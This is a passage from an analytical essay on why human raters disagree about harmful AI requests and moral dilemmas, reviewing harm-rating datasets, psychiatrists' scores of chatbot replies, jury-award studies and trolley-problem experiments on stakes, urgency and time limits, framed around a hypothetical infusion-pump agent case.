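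The harm scale has the same problem. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote 11 versions of each of 5,692 starting requests, one for each step on the scale from 0 to 1. Its instructions listed several ways to make a request more harmful, one of which was to have it considered "morally wrong by a larger proportion of the general population". For the middle of the scale, the instructions therefore partly called for requests that some people would object to and others wouldn't. The raters' disagreement about those requests partly shows that the model followed its instructions.

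The steps also change how clear the user's intentions are, often more than they change what could go wrong. In one series about guns, the user at level 0 asks how to buy one legally. At 0.5, the user has heard of no-questions-asked private sales and wonders whether they are really untraceable. At 1.0, the user wants a guide to smuggling and selling illegal guns. The worst outcome at 0.5 is that someone gets a gun and kills with it, which is hardly less grave than the worst outcome at 1.0. Raters had to imagine that the AI answered helpfully and accurately, so they knew what it would do. But at 0.5, as with the request about objects used in self-harm, they had to guess the user's intentions.

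DeepSeek's harm levels correlate only moderately (0.59) with people's own sense of harm, so raters must have seen some of the requests it put in the middle as grave or harmless. Some of the drop in disagreement at the highest levels would also appear simply because ratings bunch near the end of a scale. The peak in the middle is decent evidence that ambiguous requests divide people, but much weaker evidence about how disagreement changes when everyone understands the case and more is at stake.

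### Grave cases that divide experts and grave cases that don't

The psychiatrists' ratings of AI replies follow a different curve. Jafari and colleagues wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, covering ten kinds of risk, and used clinical scales to make each message mild, moderate or severe. Four language models answered every message, producing the 360 replies. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then separately scored the replies on eight five-point scales for qualities such as empathy, correctness and potential harm.

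The psychiatrists disagreed most about severe messages and least about moderate ones, but the differences were small. On average, their scores lay 0.512 points from their mean for low-severity messages, 0.497 for moderate ones and 0.552 for severe ones. When two psychiatrists agree and the third is one point away, the average distance is 0.44, so the rise from moderate to severe would occur if one set of scores in eight changed from unanimous to that pattern. The model that wrote the reply mattered almost as much, with an average distance of 0.546 for Grok-4 and 0.502 for Llama 3.2.

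The significance test reported with these results compares replies about suicide with replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), not replies at different severity levels. The gap is 0.137 points (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256). Those two risks come from near the top and the very bottom of a list of ten, so the gap between them is larger than the gap between most other pairs.

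| What the reply might do | Average distance from the mean score |
|---|---|
| Reinforce hallucinations | 0.602 |
| Support suicidal thoughts | 0.598 |
| Support self-harm | 0.566 |
| Collude with delusions | 0.564 |
| Reinforce hopelessness | 0.495 |
| Encourage avoidance | 0.492 |
| Support continued substance use | 0.482 |
| Reinforce obsessive behaviour | 0.475 |
| Reinforce a distorted body image | 0.469 |
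| Punish ADHD behaviour | 0.461 |

The paper names suicide and self-harm as the subjects of greatest disagreement, but its own table puts hallucinations slightly ahead. The gap after the fourth row is more striking, with hallucinations, suicide, self-harm and delusions all above 0.56 and everything else below 0.50. Danger to life doesn't explain the gap. Addiction and eating disorders also kill people, yet the psychiatrists disagreed hardly more about those replies than about the replies on ADHD.

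For each of the top four, the kind reply may differ from the safe one. Someone who hears voices needs to feel believed, but a reply that takes the voices seriously may strengthen them. Someone who mentions suicide may need firm direction to a crisis line, or may stop talking as soon as they get it. With substance use, it is easier to write a reply that is both warm and safe. This explanation for why the list divides where it does is a guess, and the psychiatrists' interviews only partly support it.

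The reliability coefficients in the study are very low. The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087, for whether a reply kept to proper boundaries, to 0.295, for active listening, and was 0.269 for all the scales together. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the range only to between 0.223 and 0.556. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from −0.203 to 0.209. Coefficients can be low because raters disagree or because the replies are much alike, and both reasons seem to apply here. On boundaries, the psychiatrists were far apart, with the strictest giving an average of 2.1 and the most lenient 3.8. On the severity of potential harm, the same strict psychiatrist gave an average of 4.73, where 5 means no foreseeable harm. This psychiatrist therefore judged nearly all the replies safe, which left little variation in the scores.

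The paper's discussion treats those harm scores as a sign that the strictest psychiatrist saw the most danger, which contradicts the rubric in its appendix. If the rubric is right, the psychiatrist who rated the AI's boundaries most strictly was the least worried that its replies would hurt anyone, and the strictness had little to do with how severe the harm was.

The negative alpha for boundaries could simply reflect a constant difference in how strictly the psychiatrists scored. Jafari and colleagues take it to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low, but alpha can be negative without that pattern. If one rater gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, they would never rank two replies in opposite orders. The average squared difference between their scores for the same reply would still be about twice the average between any two scores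 in the dataset, which makes alpha about −1.

The paper calls its result an existence proof, claiming only that trained experts sometimes disagree widely about grave cases. Three raters are enough to show that, but not to show how much psychiatrists in general disagree or whether they disagree more as severity rises. The scores on 360 replies give a precise picture of how these three people differ, but adding a fourth psychiatrist could change it considerably. Each rater also scored each reply only once, so some of the extra spread on severe cases could come from raters being inconsistent in their own scoring.

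Raters in another study agreed most about some of the most concrete dangers. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) tested three language models on 175 prompts about disability. Four annotators, whose own experience included limited mobility, low vision and mental illness, labelled the 525 replies as harmful or safe, with two annotators for each reply. The two disagreed about 27% of the replies. Physical harm was one of the two categories with the highest agreement. A typical example is a reply that tells a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done, which is clearly dangerous even to someone who knows little about disability.

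Agreement was lowest for replies that might express pity (kappa 0.09) and next lowest for erasure (kappa 0.18), meaning replies that ignore a disability when it matters. Yet annotators had rated the erasure prompts among the most harmful in the set, at an average of 4.55 out of 5. They took both erasure and physical harm seriously, but agreed much more about physical harm. Kim and colleagues attribute the disagreement to norms that disabled people themselves contest rather than to vague instructions, since the same instructions produced agreement about physical harm.

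These comparisons are rough. Physical harm and erasure had ten prompts and 30 replies each, and a kappa from 30 replies has a standard error of around 0.2. Kappa also depends on how often annotators call a reply harmful. Measured simply by the share of replies the two annotators labelled differently, disagreement was highest for denial of rights and advice about disability identity, at 33% each.

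### Agreeing that something is grave but not what to do about it

Li and colleagues asked how harmful a request was, while Jafari and colleagues mostly asked how good a reply was. People can agree on the first kind of question and still disagree widely on the second, and research on punishment shows how large that difference in agreement can be.

People agree closely on which crimes are worse than others. In *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice* (2007), the legal scholar Paul Robinson and the psychologist Robert Kurzban asked people to rank 24 short case descriptions, ranging from blameless mistakes to murder, by how much punishment the offender deserved. Agreement among the participants was 0.95, on a scale where 1 means everyone gives the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. They agreed less about drug crimes and other offences outside the core of violence, theft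 and fraud.

Part of that score comes from the variety of the cases, since almost anyone would rank a murder as worse than a mistake. A ranking also leaves out how much punishment each offender should get. Two people can produce the same ranking even if one would imprison the thief for a month and the other for ten years.

Before they co-wrote the book on unwanted variation in judgment, Daniel Kahneman and Cass Sunstein encountered this problem when they studied juries with David Schkade. For *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), they gave 899 jury-eligible Texans short accounts of lawsuits against companies. In one, a child swallowed too many allergy pills because the childproof cap was faulty. One group rated how outrageous the company's conduct was, a second rated how severely it deserved punishment, and a third set punitive damages, the money a company pays as punishment on top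 of compensating the victim.

People agreed well about outrage and about how severe the punishment should be, but their dollar awards were erratic, even when the researchers combined individual answers to simulate whole juries. The researchers' explanation was that a rating scale has the same top and bottom for everyone, whereas dollars have no upper limit and jurors have no standard for converting outrage into money. Each juror picks a conversion rate more or less arbitrarily and then applies it fairly consistently.

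On a scale with no upper limit, such as dollars or prison terms, the spread of judgments can grow with severity even when people's relative disagreement stays the same. Suppose Dana awards $20,000 in a mild case and $1 million in a grave one, while Eli awards $100,000 and $5 million. Both award fifty times as much in the grave case, and Eli always awards five times as much as Dana, but the gap between them grows from $80,000 to $4 million. Taking logarithms of the awards before comparing their spread would remove this effect.

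Worse injuries raised the awards but barely affected ratings of how outrageous the conduct was, presumably because a company that ignores a faulty cap behaves just as badly whether or not the child recovers. More severe harm can therefore change what people want done about an act without changing how bad they think the act was.

Deliberation made jury awards even less predictable. In *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000), the same three researchers assembled more than 500 mock juries from about 3,000 people. Jurors first recorded their own judgments and then tried to reach a verdict together. When they rated how severe the punishment should be, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones. When they chose a sum of money, juries tended to award more than their median member had wanted beforehand. The researchers suggested that it is easier to argue for a larger award than a smaller one.

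This result is easy to miss because the members of a jury that reaches a verdict no longer disagree, so the unpredictability is visible only when several juries hear the same case. If a developer has one panel discuss each pump incident until everyone agrees, the panel will produce a single label for each incident, and the developer won't be able to tell from the labels whether another panel would have decided differently. Jafari and colleagues similarly note that longer practice together might have brought the psychiatrists' scores in their study closer, but that the scores would then have measured conformity as well as professional judgment.

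Ratings of AI show some of the same pattern as the dollar awards. Kim and colleagues' four annotators ranked the categories of disability harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but one annotator's median rating of the prompts was 2 and another's was 4. They seem to have agreed about which harms were worse but disagreed about how high to rate them.

Dana and Eli agree about values. Most of their disagreement would disappear if someone gave them a shared exchange rate, such as a list of past awards. The psychiatrists' disagreement is harder to remove, because their scales already described what each score meant. In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different purpose for a good reply.

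The first psychiatrist put safety first, starting with the question "could this hurt someone?", and generally passed a reply that avoided active harm, even if it did little for the person. The second cared most about whether the person would go on to get help, and counted a safe reply as a real failure if it was "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". The third thought a good reply depends on the reader's culture and circumstances, which an AI can't know, and so expected the AI to be explicit about its limits.

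Suppose a suicidal user gets a polite reply that only lists three crisis lines. The first psychiatrist would probably approve and the second probably wouldn't, while the third would want to know whether the user had anyone to call and whether the AI had made clear that it was an AI. They can disagree in this way even if they agree on how serious suicide is, and the more serious they think it is, the more reason each has to insist on their own standard.

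Disagreement among raters of the infusion-pump case could depend on what they are asked. If they rate how bad it would be to cut off forty patients' drugs on a scale with no fixed points, they may differ only in how they use numbers. Asking them to choose between halting the pumps and paging a nurse avoids that problem, because they don't have to turn a judgment into a number. But even if they all put forty deaths at the very top of a severity scale, they could still disagree about whether to halt the pumps.

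### Whether severity or conflict drives the spread

If severity drove disagreement, serious cases would divide people whether or not both sides had good arguments, and minor cases would not. The Reddit dilemmas can partly test this. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate the stakes of all 135 dilemmas from 1 to 7, ignoring who was at fault. The lowest-rated dilemmas included one about refusing to let someone whose children were waiting cut in line. The highest-rated dilemma was about a person who had handed a sister's child over to protective services.

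The severity analysis in the paper's appendix measures changes of mind, not how divided Reddit users were. Participants in the experiment judged a dilemma, saw how other people had judged it or how certain those people were, and then judged it again. They were just as likely to change their minds when the stakes were high as when they were low. This is only mild evidence against the idea that people hold firmer views about grave matters, because each dilemma received just six to ten responses in each version of the experiment.

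Reddit users can split over a dilemma even when the stakes are not serious. The researchers chose 105 of the dilemmas because at least 30% of Reddit verdicts were on the minority side, and the other 30 because the minority was smaller. The language model gave 48 dilemmas a severity of 5 or more, which meant serious and lasting consequences. Even if all 30 of the less divisive dilemmas were among those 48, the other 18 must have divided people. By the same reasoning, at least 57 of the 87 dilemmas with lower stakes must have divided people too. Because the researchers sought out controversial dilemmas, these counts can't show how often serious and minor dilemmas divide people on Reddit as a whole.

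The examples so far can be sorted by how much is at stake and by whether there is a serious consideration on each side:

| | Nearly everything points one way | Serious considerations conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Less at stake | Help with a résumé: raters mostly agree | Everyday quarrels on Reddit: many divide readers |
| More at stake | Car-bomb targets, or a blind user told to touch a hot pan: raters mostly agree | Replies to suicidal or psychotic users: psychiatrists disagree most |

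The columns differ much more than the rows, which fits the idea that conflict drives the spread but is far from proving it. The cases come from different studies with different raters and scales. It is also easy to find a conflict in a case once you know people disagreed about it, and the cases above were sorted with that knowledge.

Severity may still increase disagreement where aims of care already conflict. Of all the combinations of condition and severity, the psychiatrists disagreed most about severe depression, at 0.649 points from the mean, compared with 0.552 for severe cases of all kinds. Competing aims may be harder to reconcile when a patient might die than when the patient is only a little low. But the figure for severe depression was the highest of a few dozen noisy estimates, so it probably overstates the disagreement.

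Another objection is that the psychiatrists may have disagreed about facts. The paper cites a review that found doctors' predictions of suicide only slightly better than chance, and the psychiatrists knew nothing about the user beyond one message. The second psychiatrist said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." If one of them pictured a lonely teenager and another an adult with a therapist, they could score the same reply differently even if they shared the same values. This problem is probably worse in severe cases, because more depends on the missing details.

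Li and colleagues' results also weaken the conflict explanation somewhat. If clashing values drive the spread, people's values should predict what they find harmful. The researchers measured raters' moral concerns, life values, empathy, politics, religion and other background traits. Together these traits accounted for 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed them to interact with one another, while the content of the requests accounted for 27%. Some traits changed how much weight people gave to particular harms. For example, harm to children affected liberal raters' ratings very slightly more than conservative raters'.

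That could mean that conflicts of value matter less than they appear to, or that short questionnaires measure them poorly. Some evidence supports the second reading. When the researchers gave the language model GPT-4.1 a hundred of one person's ratings, it predicted that person's other ratings with an average error of about 20 points out of 100, compared with about 25 points when they gave it the whole group's average ratings instead. So raters differ in lasting ways that the questionnaires mostly missed. Some of the improvement may come only from learning whether a person is strict or lenient, not how they weigh one harm against another.

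A better test would measure conflict before disagreement. One group could read each case and rate the best reason for acting and the best reason against. A different group could then judge what the agent should do. If the spread in the second group's judgments depends on how evenly the reasons balance, and severity explains none of the remaining spread, then conflict is the better explanation.

The pump case would suit such a test because the conflict can change while the stakes stay the same. In one version, forty patients will die unless the agent halts the pumps, and none of them needs the drugs for the next hour. In another, halting the pumps would still save the forty but might kill ten other patients who are on norepinephrine. If severity determines how much raters disagree, changing the forty deaths to forty rashes should change the level of disagreement in both versions. If conflict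 determines it, nearly everyone will approve of the halt in the first version whatever the harm, and severity will affect disagreement only in the second.

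## How larger numbers of lives and emergencies move opinion toward or away from an even split

Once halting the pumps would itself kill someone, raters have to decide how many lives it must save to be justified. One might say two, another fifty, and a third that no number is enough. If people think roughly like this, higher stakes can either widen or narrow disagreement, and a short calculation shows when each happens.

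### A threshold for each rater

Suppose halting the pumps is certain to kill one patient on norepinephrine and save n others. Each rater has a personal threshold and approves of the halt if n reaches it. Let F(n) be the share of raters whose threshold is n or lower, and who therefore approve. The variance of the raters' yes/no answers is F(n)(1 − F(n)). As n grows, F(n) never falls, so the variance grows until half the raters approve and shrinks after that.

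In the invented panel below, 15 of the 100 raters would never approve.

| Patients saved | Raters who approve | Variance | Variance without the 15 refusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 45 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 60 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 40 | 75 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 85 | 0.13 | 0 |

A researcher would find more disagreement at five lives than at two, but less at 500 than at ten. Comparing two lives with forty would show little change in the level of disagreement, even though more than half the panel had switched sides.

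Once everyone except the refusers approves, the variance is 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13, and saving more patients can't reduce it. But if 60 of the 100 people, rather than 15, would never approve, approval can't exceed 40%, so raising the number of lives can only widen the spread.

The model treats thresholds as fixed, which is too simple. In the kidney-allocation study, people contradicted themselves more often when the choice was close. Someone whose threshold is about five lives will probably waver at four or six but be steady at 500, so some of the disagreement near an even split may come from people wavering.

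### Experiments that change the number of lives

An experiment in *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, shows most clearly the rise and fall that the model predicts. A man called Harry can save people from a terrorist attack only by a plan that kills someone else. Participants rated how confident they were that he should go ahead, from −5 to 5. When 99 people would die to save 100, most were confident that he shouldn't. They were about evenly split when one would die to save two, and when one would die to save 100, most were confident that he should.

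Killing 99 to save 100 and killing one to save two both leave one more person alive, so participants can't have been judging by the difference and seem to have judged by the ratio of deaths to lives saved. A second experiment kept the ratio fixed and compared killing one to save two, 10 to save 20, and 100 to save 200. The average answers were nearly identical. Nelkin and colleagues think this makes sense, because killing 100 to save 200 looks equivalent to making the one-for-two trade 100 times.

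In the pump case, higher stakes often mean more deaths on both sides. If halting would kill ten patients and save forty, a fault across several hospitals might mean that halting would kill 100 and save 400. If raters' thresholds are ratios of lives saved to lives lost, the panel should split the same way in both cases. But the fixed-ratio result covers only averages, so raters could have moved further apart around the same average.

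Probabilities also affect the ratio. In another of these experiments, a rocket would destroy a missile that was about to kill five people, but the rocket might kill others. Participants responded to the expected ratio, which is the expected number of lives saved divided by the expected number lost. Two raters with the same threshold can therefore disagree because they estimate the probabilities differently. Suppose forty patients will die if the dosing fault is real, and halting the pumps will kill four. A rater who thinks the fault is 70% likely gets an expected ratio of seven to one, while a rater who thinks it is 20% likely gets two to one.

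Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, report this line of research and conclude that people seem to have different personal thresholds, which is the model's central assumption. The averages alone couldn't establish this, since they would also rise if everyone became a little more confident at the same rate.

Numbers had a weaker effect in a study with a wider range of dilemmas. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013) gave 240 students 15 moral dilemmas each. For every dilemma, the students said whether the sacrifice was acceptable and whether they would make it themselves. Four groups of 30 read versions that differed in how many people would benefit.

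| People who benefit | Call it acceptable | Minority share | Would do it | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than four | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Second-smallest number | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Second-largest number | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Hundreds or thousands | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

As the number of lives at stake grew, the students moved to an even split on whether the sacrifice was acceptable and past an even split on whether they would do it. Higher stakes therefore widened disagreement on the first question and narrowed it on the second, even though the students and stories were the same. This is consistent with the model if people need more lives to call a killing acceptable than to say they would do it. However, the trend on the second question is uneven, and the groups were small.

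The captions of the paper's two tables seem to be swapped, but the methods section and odds ratios show which figures are for the number of lives. The abstract says the number of lives had no effect, while the results report a clear effect on both questions. Because the shares are averages over 15 dilemmas, they can make students look more divided than they were on any single dilemma.

Only 15 more students in every 100 found the sacrifice acceptable when it would save hundreds or thousands of people instead of two or three. The half who still objected would either refuse at any number or accept only for an enormous one. Yet most participants were confident that Harry should kill one person to save 100, so the size of the refusing group must depend heavily on the story and the question. It also depends on how close the student is to the victim. In the other four groups, 30% of students would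 sacrifice a parent, child or sibling, and 58% would sacrifice someone they weren't close to, a bigger difference than increasing the number of lives saved made.

Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014), in *Efficient kill-save ratios ease up the cognitive demands on counterintuitive moral utilitarianism*, found that people gave more utilitarian responses when one death would save 500. This alone doesn't show that they disagreed less, because a rise in the utilitarian share from 30% to 45% would bring opinion closer to an even split, while a rise from 60% to 85% would move it further away. At this ratio, occupying people with a second task also no longer affected their answers. Under the model, this may be because a distraction mostly changes the answers of people whose thresholds are near the number of lives saved, and probably few people have a threshold near 500.

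### Threshold deontology

Philosophers have a theory with the same structure, called threshold deontology. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, can be wrong even when they lead to the best results. Consequentialists judge an act only by its results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* gives a well-known case against consequentialists, in which a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five. An absolute deontologist wouldn't kill one person even to save a city, while a threshold deontologist accepts the prohibition on killing but thinks that high enough stakes override it.

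In the model, a strict consequentialist approves of killing one person as soon as it saves two, an absolute deontologist never approves, and a threshold deontologist approves only at some higher number. Writers on threshold deontology usually set the threshold very high. Robert Nozick reserved the exception for "catastrophic moral horror", and Michael Walzer for "supreme emergency". The participants who judged Harry's plan apparently had a much lower threshold.

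The theory holds only if people can think that an act breaks a moral rule and is still right. Nichols and Mallon found in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules* that people do distinguish breaking a rule from doing something wrong all things considered. Raters of the pump case might all agree that the agent broke a rule by killing a patient, but disagree about whether it should have. A form that asks only for an overall verdict would not record their agreement.

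The main objection is that any threshold looks arbitrary. If it is ten, the agent must let nine patients die rather than kill one, but may kill one to save ten. The tenth patient's life is worth no more than the ninth's, so it is unclear why adding it should make a forbidden killing permissible. A defender can say that the boundary is vague, like the one between a few grains of sand and a heap, or that societies often need a line somewhere, as with speed limits. Both replies are reasonable, but neither helps a rater choose a number. Ratios have the same problem, because choosing four to one over three to one is as hard to defend as choosing ten over nine.

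This weakness in the theory would explain a good deal of disagreement. If no argument can establish a specific number, people who share every principle can still choose different thresholds, and debating the principles won't settle the difference. An agreed convention might help, much as a list of past awards would help jurors who can't translate their outrage into a dollar amount.

A consequentialist can also have a threshold, if they count a killing as several times worse than an ordinary death. Nelkin and colleagues reply that the people at risk in their scenarios would otherwise be killed too, so one killing would still be better than two. That reply doesn't apply to the pumps, where a dosing fault rather than a murderer would cause the deaths. A rater who approves of the halt for five lives but not for two could therefore hold either theory.

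### What changes when there are ninety seconds left

Urgency can split a panel without changing anyone's threshold. Suppose that, with an hour to spare, 80 of 100 raters want the agent to page a nurse, 12 want it to halt the pumps and 8 want it to let them run. With only ninety seconds, no nurse could arrive in time, so paging is no longer an option. If 45 of the 80 now choose to halt the pumps and 35 choose to let them run, the panel divides 57 to 43. Those 80 raters always disagreed about what to do if nobody could come, but their disagreement didn't show while they could all choose paging.

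Berman and Kupor describe a choice with a similar middle answer. An official can create farmland for 100 families without harming the rainforest, or feed 500 families by clearing an acre of it. An official who picks the first plan does less good but doesn't have to decide whether helping 400 more families is worth clearing an acre of rainforest. Paging a nurse lets raters avoid the same kind of question.

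But an emergency also gives the agent an excuse, because it had nobody to ask and no time to wait. A rater who wants nurses to make these decisions can accept that excuse and still hold that view. In the model, the excuse lowers people's thresholds for approval. A modest drop brings the panel closer to an even split if only 20% would otherwise have approved, but moves it further away if 60% would have approved anyway.

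Urgency can also change the stakes without changing the number of lives in the story. Suppose there is a 90% chance that someone on the ward will notice the fault within an hour and save all forty patients. Halting the pumps immediately then saves four lives on average. With only ninety seconds left, halting them saves nearly forty, so the expected ratio is about ten times as high.

In *Moral judgment reloaded*, Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014) revised 46 published dilemmas. Some of the older versions told participants that the sacrifice was the only way to prevent more deaths, and others didn't. The researchers recommend saying this once in the general instructions, because mentioning it in only some stories could bias the answers. They also controlled whether the victim would have died anyway, as in a story where a helicopter will crash, killing everyone including a patient, unless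 the rescuer throws that patient out. Participants' judgments were sensitive to this feature. In the pump case, if the fault is also about to kill the patient on norepinephrine, even some of the people who would otherwise refuse might approve of the halt, which would reduce the minimum level of disagreement.

None of these experiments changes only how soon the harm arrives. The business-ethics experiment on moral intensity did estimate how much weight people give to immediacy, but not how much immediacy makes their judgments differ. The evidence therefore can't show whether urgency divides people by removing the middle answer more than it unites them by supplying an excuse.

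### Real stakes and imagined ones

Nearly all of this research uses hypothetical cases. A rater who reads about forty deaths knows that no one will die as a result of the rating, and people sometimes choose very differently when the consequences are real.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, told students that five mice would receive a painful electric shock unless the students pressed a button to shock a single mouse instead. The shocks were fake. Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% didn't press the button. Of the 83 who only read about the situation, 34% said they wouldn't press it. The variance of the responses was therefore 0.13 with real cages and 0.22 on paper. Under the model, some of those who refuse on paper would press the button if they faced real cages.

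Other explanations are possible. The students in the laboratory had a 20-second countdown in front of them, while the others only read that there would be one, so the real version added time pressure as well as real stakes. The laboratory students were, on average, 55% sure that no shocks would come. Still, answers to ten standard dilemmas predicted what students said they would do with imaginary mice but not what they did with real ones.

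Real stakes don't always narrow the spread. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave people £20 to keep or spend on sparing a stranger from electric shocks. The 26 who only imagined this kept £1.53 on average, and the 20 who believed it was happening kept £12.52. The standard deviations were similar, at £5.43 and £4.80, but the groups were very different. The imagined figures are what you would get if 24 people kept nothing and two kept all £20, which is near-consensus. In the real version, everyone kept something and the amounts varied. The study also tested selfishness more than sacrifice, and people rating an AI agent usually don't stand to gain or lose money by their answer.

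*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a later experiment, had 794 participants choose between letting two volunteers receive a real shock and redirecting it to a third. This time, answers to hypothetical dilemmas predicted the real choices moderately well. Each participant chose twice, and about a third switched, mostly to share out the pain. In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn quotes one who said, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before." A retest would count that switch as within-rater inconsistency, although the person was following a principle of fairness. Raters might similarly object to an agent sacrificing a patient on a ward where it had sacrificed another the week before.

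When the harm is small, hardly anyone refuses to sacrifice fewer to save more. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) replaced the people on the trolley tracks with other participants' $1 bonuses. The 301 participants decided in 15 layouts whether to divert the trolley, knowing that one decision might count. Fewer than 7% ever failed to pull the lever when doing so would have saved more bonuses, even though one layout meant destroying three to save five. Harry's audience split evenly over one death for two lives, which is a better ratio than three for five.

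The comparison is loose because the participants and tasks were different, but it suggests that thresholds depend on the severity of the harm as well as the ratio. Multiplying the number of deaths on both sides may not change a panel's judgments, while replacing rashes with deaths on both sides could divide the panel. Almost everyone would probably let the agent give one patient a rash to spare five others the same rash, but far fewer would let it kill one patient to save five.

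Raters judge what an agent did rather than acting themselves, so the gap between what people say and what they do is less worrying. Bialek (2019) defends hypothetical dilemmas on similar grounds, pointing out that people mostly judge other people's choices. But Colman (2019) describes an experiment in which people judged a trolley problem differently when real quiz contestants stood to lose their winnings than when they only read about it.

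How the options are presented to raters may matter as much as whether the consequences are real. Bartels (2008) found that when people judged a decision by itself, their approval depended partly on whether they endorsed moral rules. When they judged both possible choices side by side, they went by the total harm, and it no longer mattered whether the person did the harm or allowed it. Raters who compare two records of the pump agent are also judging choices side by side. A panel that divides evenly over whether the halt was acceptable might clearly prefer it to letting the pumps run.

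## What a time limit does to moral judgments

Giving raters a deadline does not change the case they are judging. Most researchers who set one want to know which answer comes to mind first, rather than how much answers vary, so many of the figures for spread below are calculated from their published results.

### The prediction that hurry favours rules

The best-known prediction comes from the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. It holds that people have a fast, automatic aversion to harming someone, which slower reasoning about the number of lives saved can override. A deadline leaves less time for that reasoning, so hurried people should give fewer utilitarian responses. The effect should be strongest when the harm is up close, as in the footbridge dilemma, where the only way to save five workmen from a runaway trolley is to push a stranger onto the tracks. People find it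 easier to accept the sacrifice in the switch dilemma, where hitting a switch diverts the trolley toward a single workman.

Even if the theory is right, fewer utilitarian responses could increase or reduce disagreement, depending on how many people would have approved without a deadline.

Some small experiments fit the theory. In Suter and Hertwig's experiment, which had 67 participants and an eight-second limit, hurried people gave fewer utilitarian responses to dilemmas like the footbridge, though not to milder ones. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, tested 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. They gave 543 people 35 seconds to answer each of four dilemmas, and made the other 559 wait 35 seconds before answering. Hurried people gave utilitarian responses 48.6% of the time, and delayed people 45.3%. That difference could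 be chance, and it is in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts.

| Dilemma | Approve, hurried | Approve, delayed | Variance, hurried | Variance, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66% | 59% | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Fumes (divert poisonous fumes from three patients to one) | 59% | 55% | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Lifeboat (throw a dying passenger overboard) | 46% | 51% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% | 0.19 | 0.13 |
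| All four together | 48.6% | 45.3% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under a time limit, approval of the push in the footbridge case rose from 15% to 25%, which brought people closer to an even split and raised the variance by nearly half. This result is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Approval of the switch also rose, but a majority already approved, so disagreement fell slightly. These changes don't appear in the bottom row of the table, where the average and the level of disagreement are the same with and without the time limit.

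Guessing can't fully explain these changes. If hurried people had guessed more often, every figure would have moved toward 50%. About 29% of people would have had to guess to raise approval of the push from 15% to 25%. The same amount of guessing would have lowered approval of the switch from 59% to about 56%, but it rose to 66%.

Even on a single dilemma, a deadline could change how firmly people hold their judgments without changing the average. Approval could stay at 50%, for example, while two firm camps became a group of people who would each answer differently tomorrow, or the reverse.

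It is also unclear how much the 35-second limit hurried anyone. Tinghög and colleagues relied on a separate experiment to check that deadlines produce snap answers, and it gave people seven seconds to choose between two bowls of jellybeans. That is weak evidence about people who have 35 seconds for a paragraph about a trolley. The comparison group had to wait before answering, so nobody in the experiment answered at their own pace, and the waiting may have changed people's answers as much as the hurrying did.

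*Pulling the lever in a hurry* (Del Popolo Cristaldi, Palmiotti and colleagues, 2024) used a tighter limit. Students read each story at their own pace, and then 25 of them had eight seconds to read the proposed action and respond, while 28 had as long as they liked. In dilemmas like the switch, hurried students chose the utilitarian option 71% of the time (variance 0.21) and unhurried students 68% (variance 0.22). In dilemmas like the footbridge, both groups chose it 22% of the time (variance 0.17).

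The paper's standard deviations describe single yes/no answers pooled across people and stories, so they can be calculated almost exactly from the averages. With only 53 students, a moderate change in spread between people could easily have gone unnoticed.

Rosas and Aguilar-Pardo (2019), in *Extreme time-pressure reveals utilitarian intuitions in sacrificial dilemmas*, argue that utilitarian responses need not come from slow reasoning. If counting lives can be a fast reaction, a time limit might raise approval in one dilemma and lower it in another, as Tinghög and colleagues found.

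*Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* (Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura, 2022) reports an experiment in which extra time reversed the majority view. 119 Japanese women students heard a version of the switch dilemma read aloud and had five seconds to mark an answer on a six-point scale. They then filled in a questionnaire and answered again without a time limit. They answered a third time after discussing the dilemma in groups of three or four for about five minutes. The share in favour of diverting the trolley fell from 52.9% with the time limit to 43.7% without it, and to 37.0% after the discussion.

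Between the first answer, given under a deadline, and the second, given without one, a narrow majority in favour became a majority against, but the variance of the yes/no answers fell only from 0.249 to 0.246. The standard deviation of the ratings on the six-point scale was also slightly lower without the deadline, at 1.15 instead of 1.24, though the difference could be due to chance. Discussion lowered the yes/no variance further, to 0.233, but the standard deviation of the ratings stayed at 1.15, so whether discussion reduced disagreement depends on the measure.

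Every student answered in the same order, so something other than the deadline may explain why their first answers differed from their later ones. The questionnaire in between asked, among other things, whether they would want to be responsible for victimising one person, which may have made them think about that responsibility before they answered again. Students who most disliked that responsibility were less inclined to divert the trolley. People who rate an AI agent's decision don't have to take responsibility for it in the same way, so more time might not make them more cautious.

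### Fairness, punishment and helping

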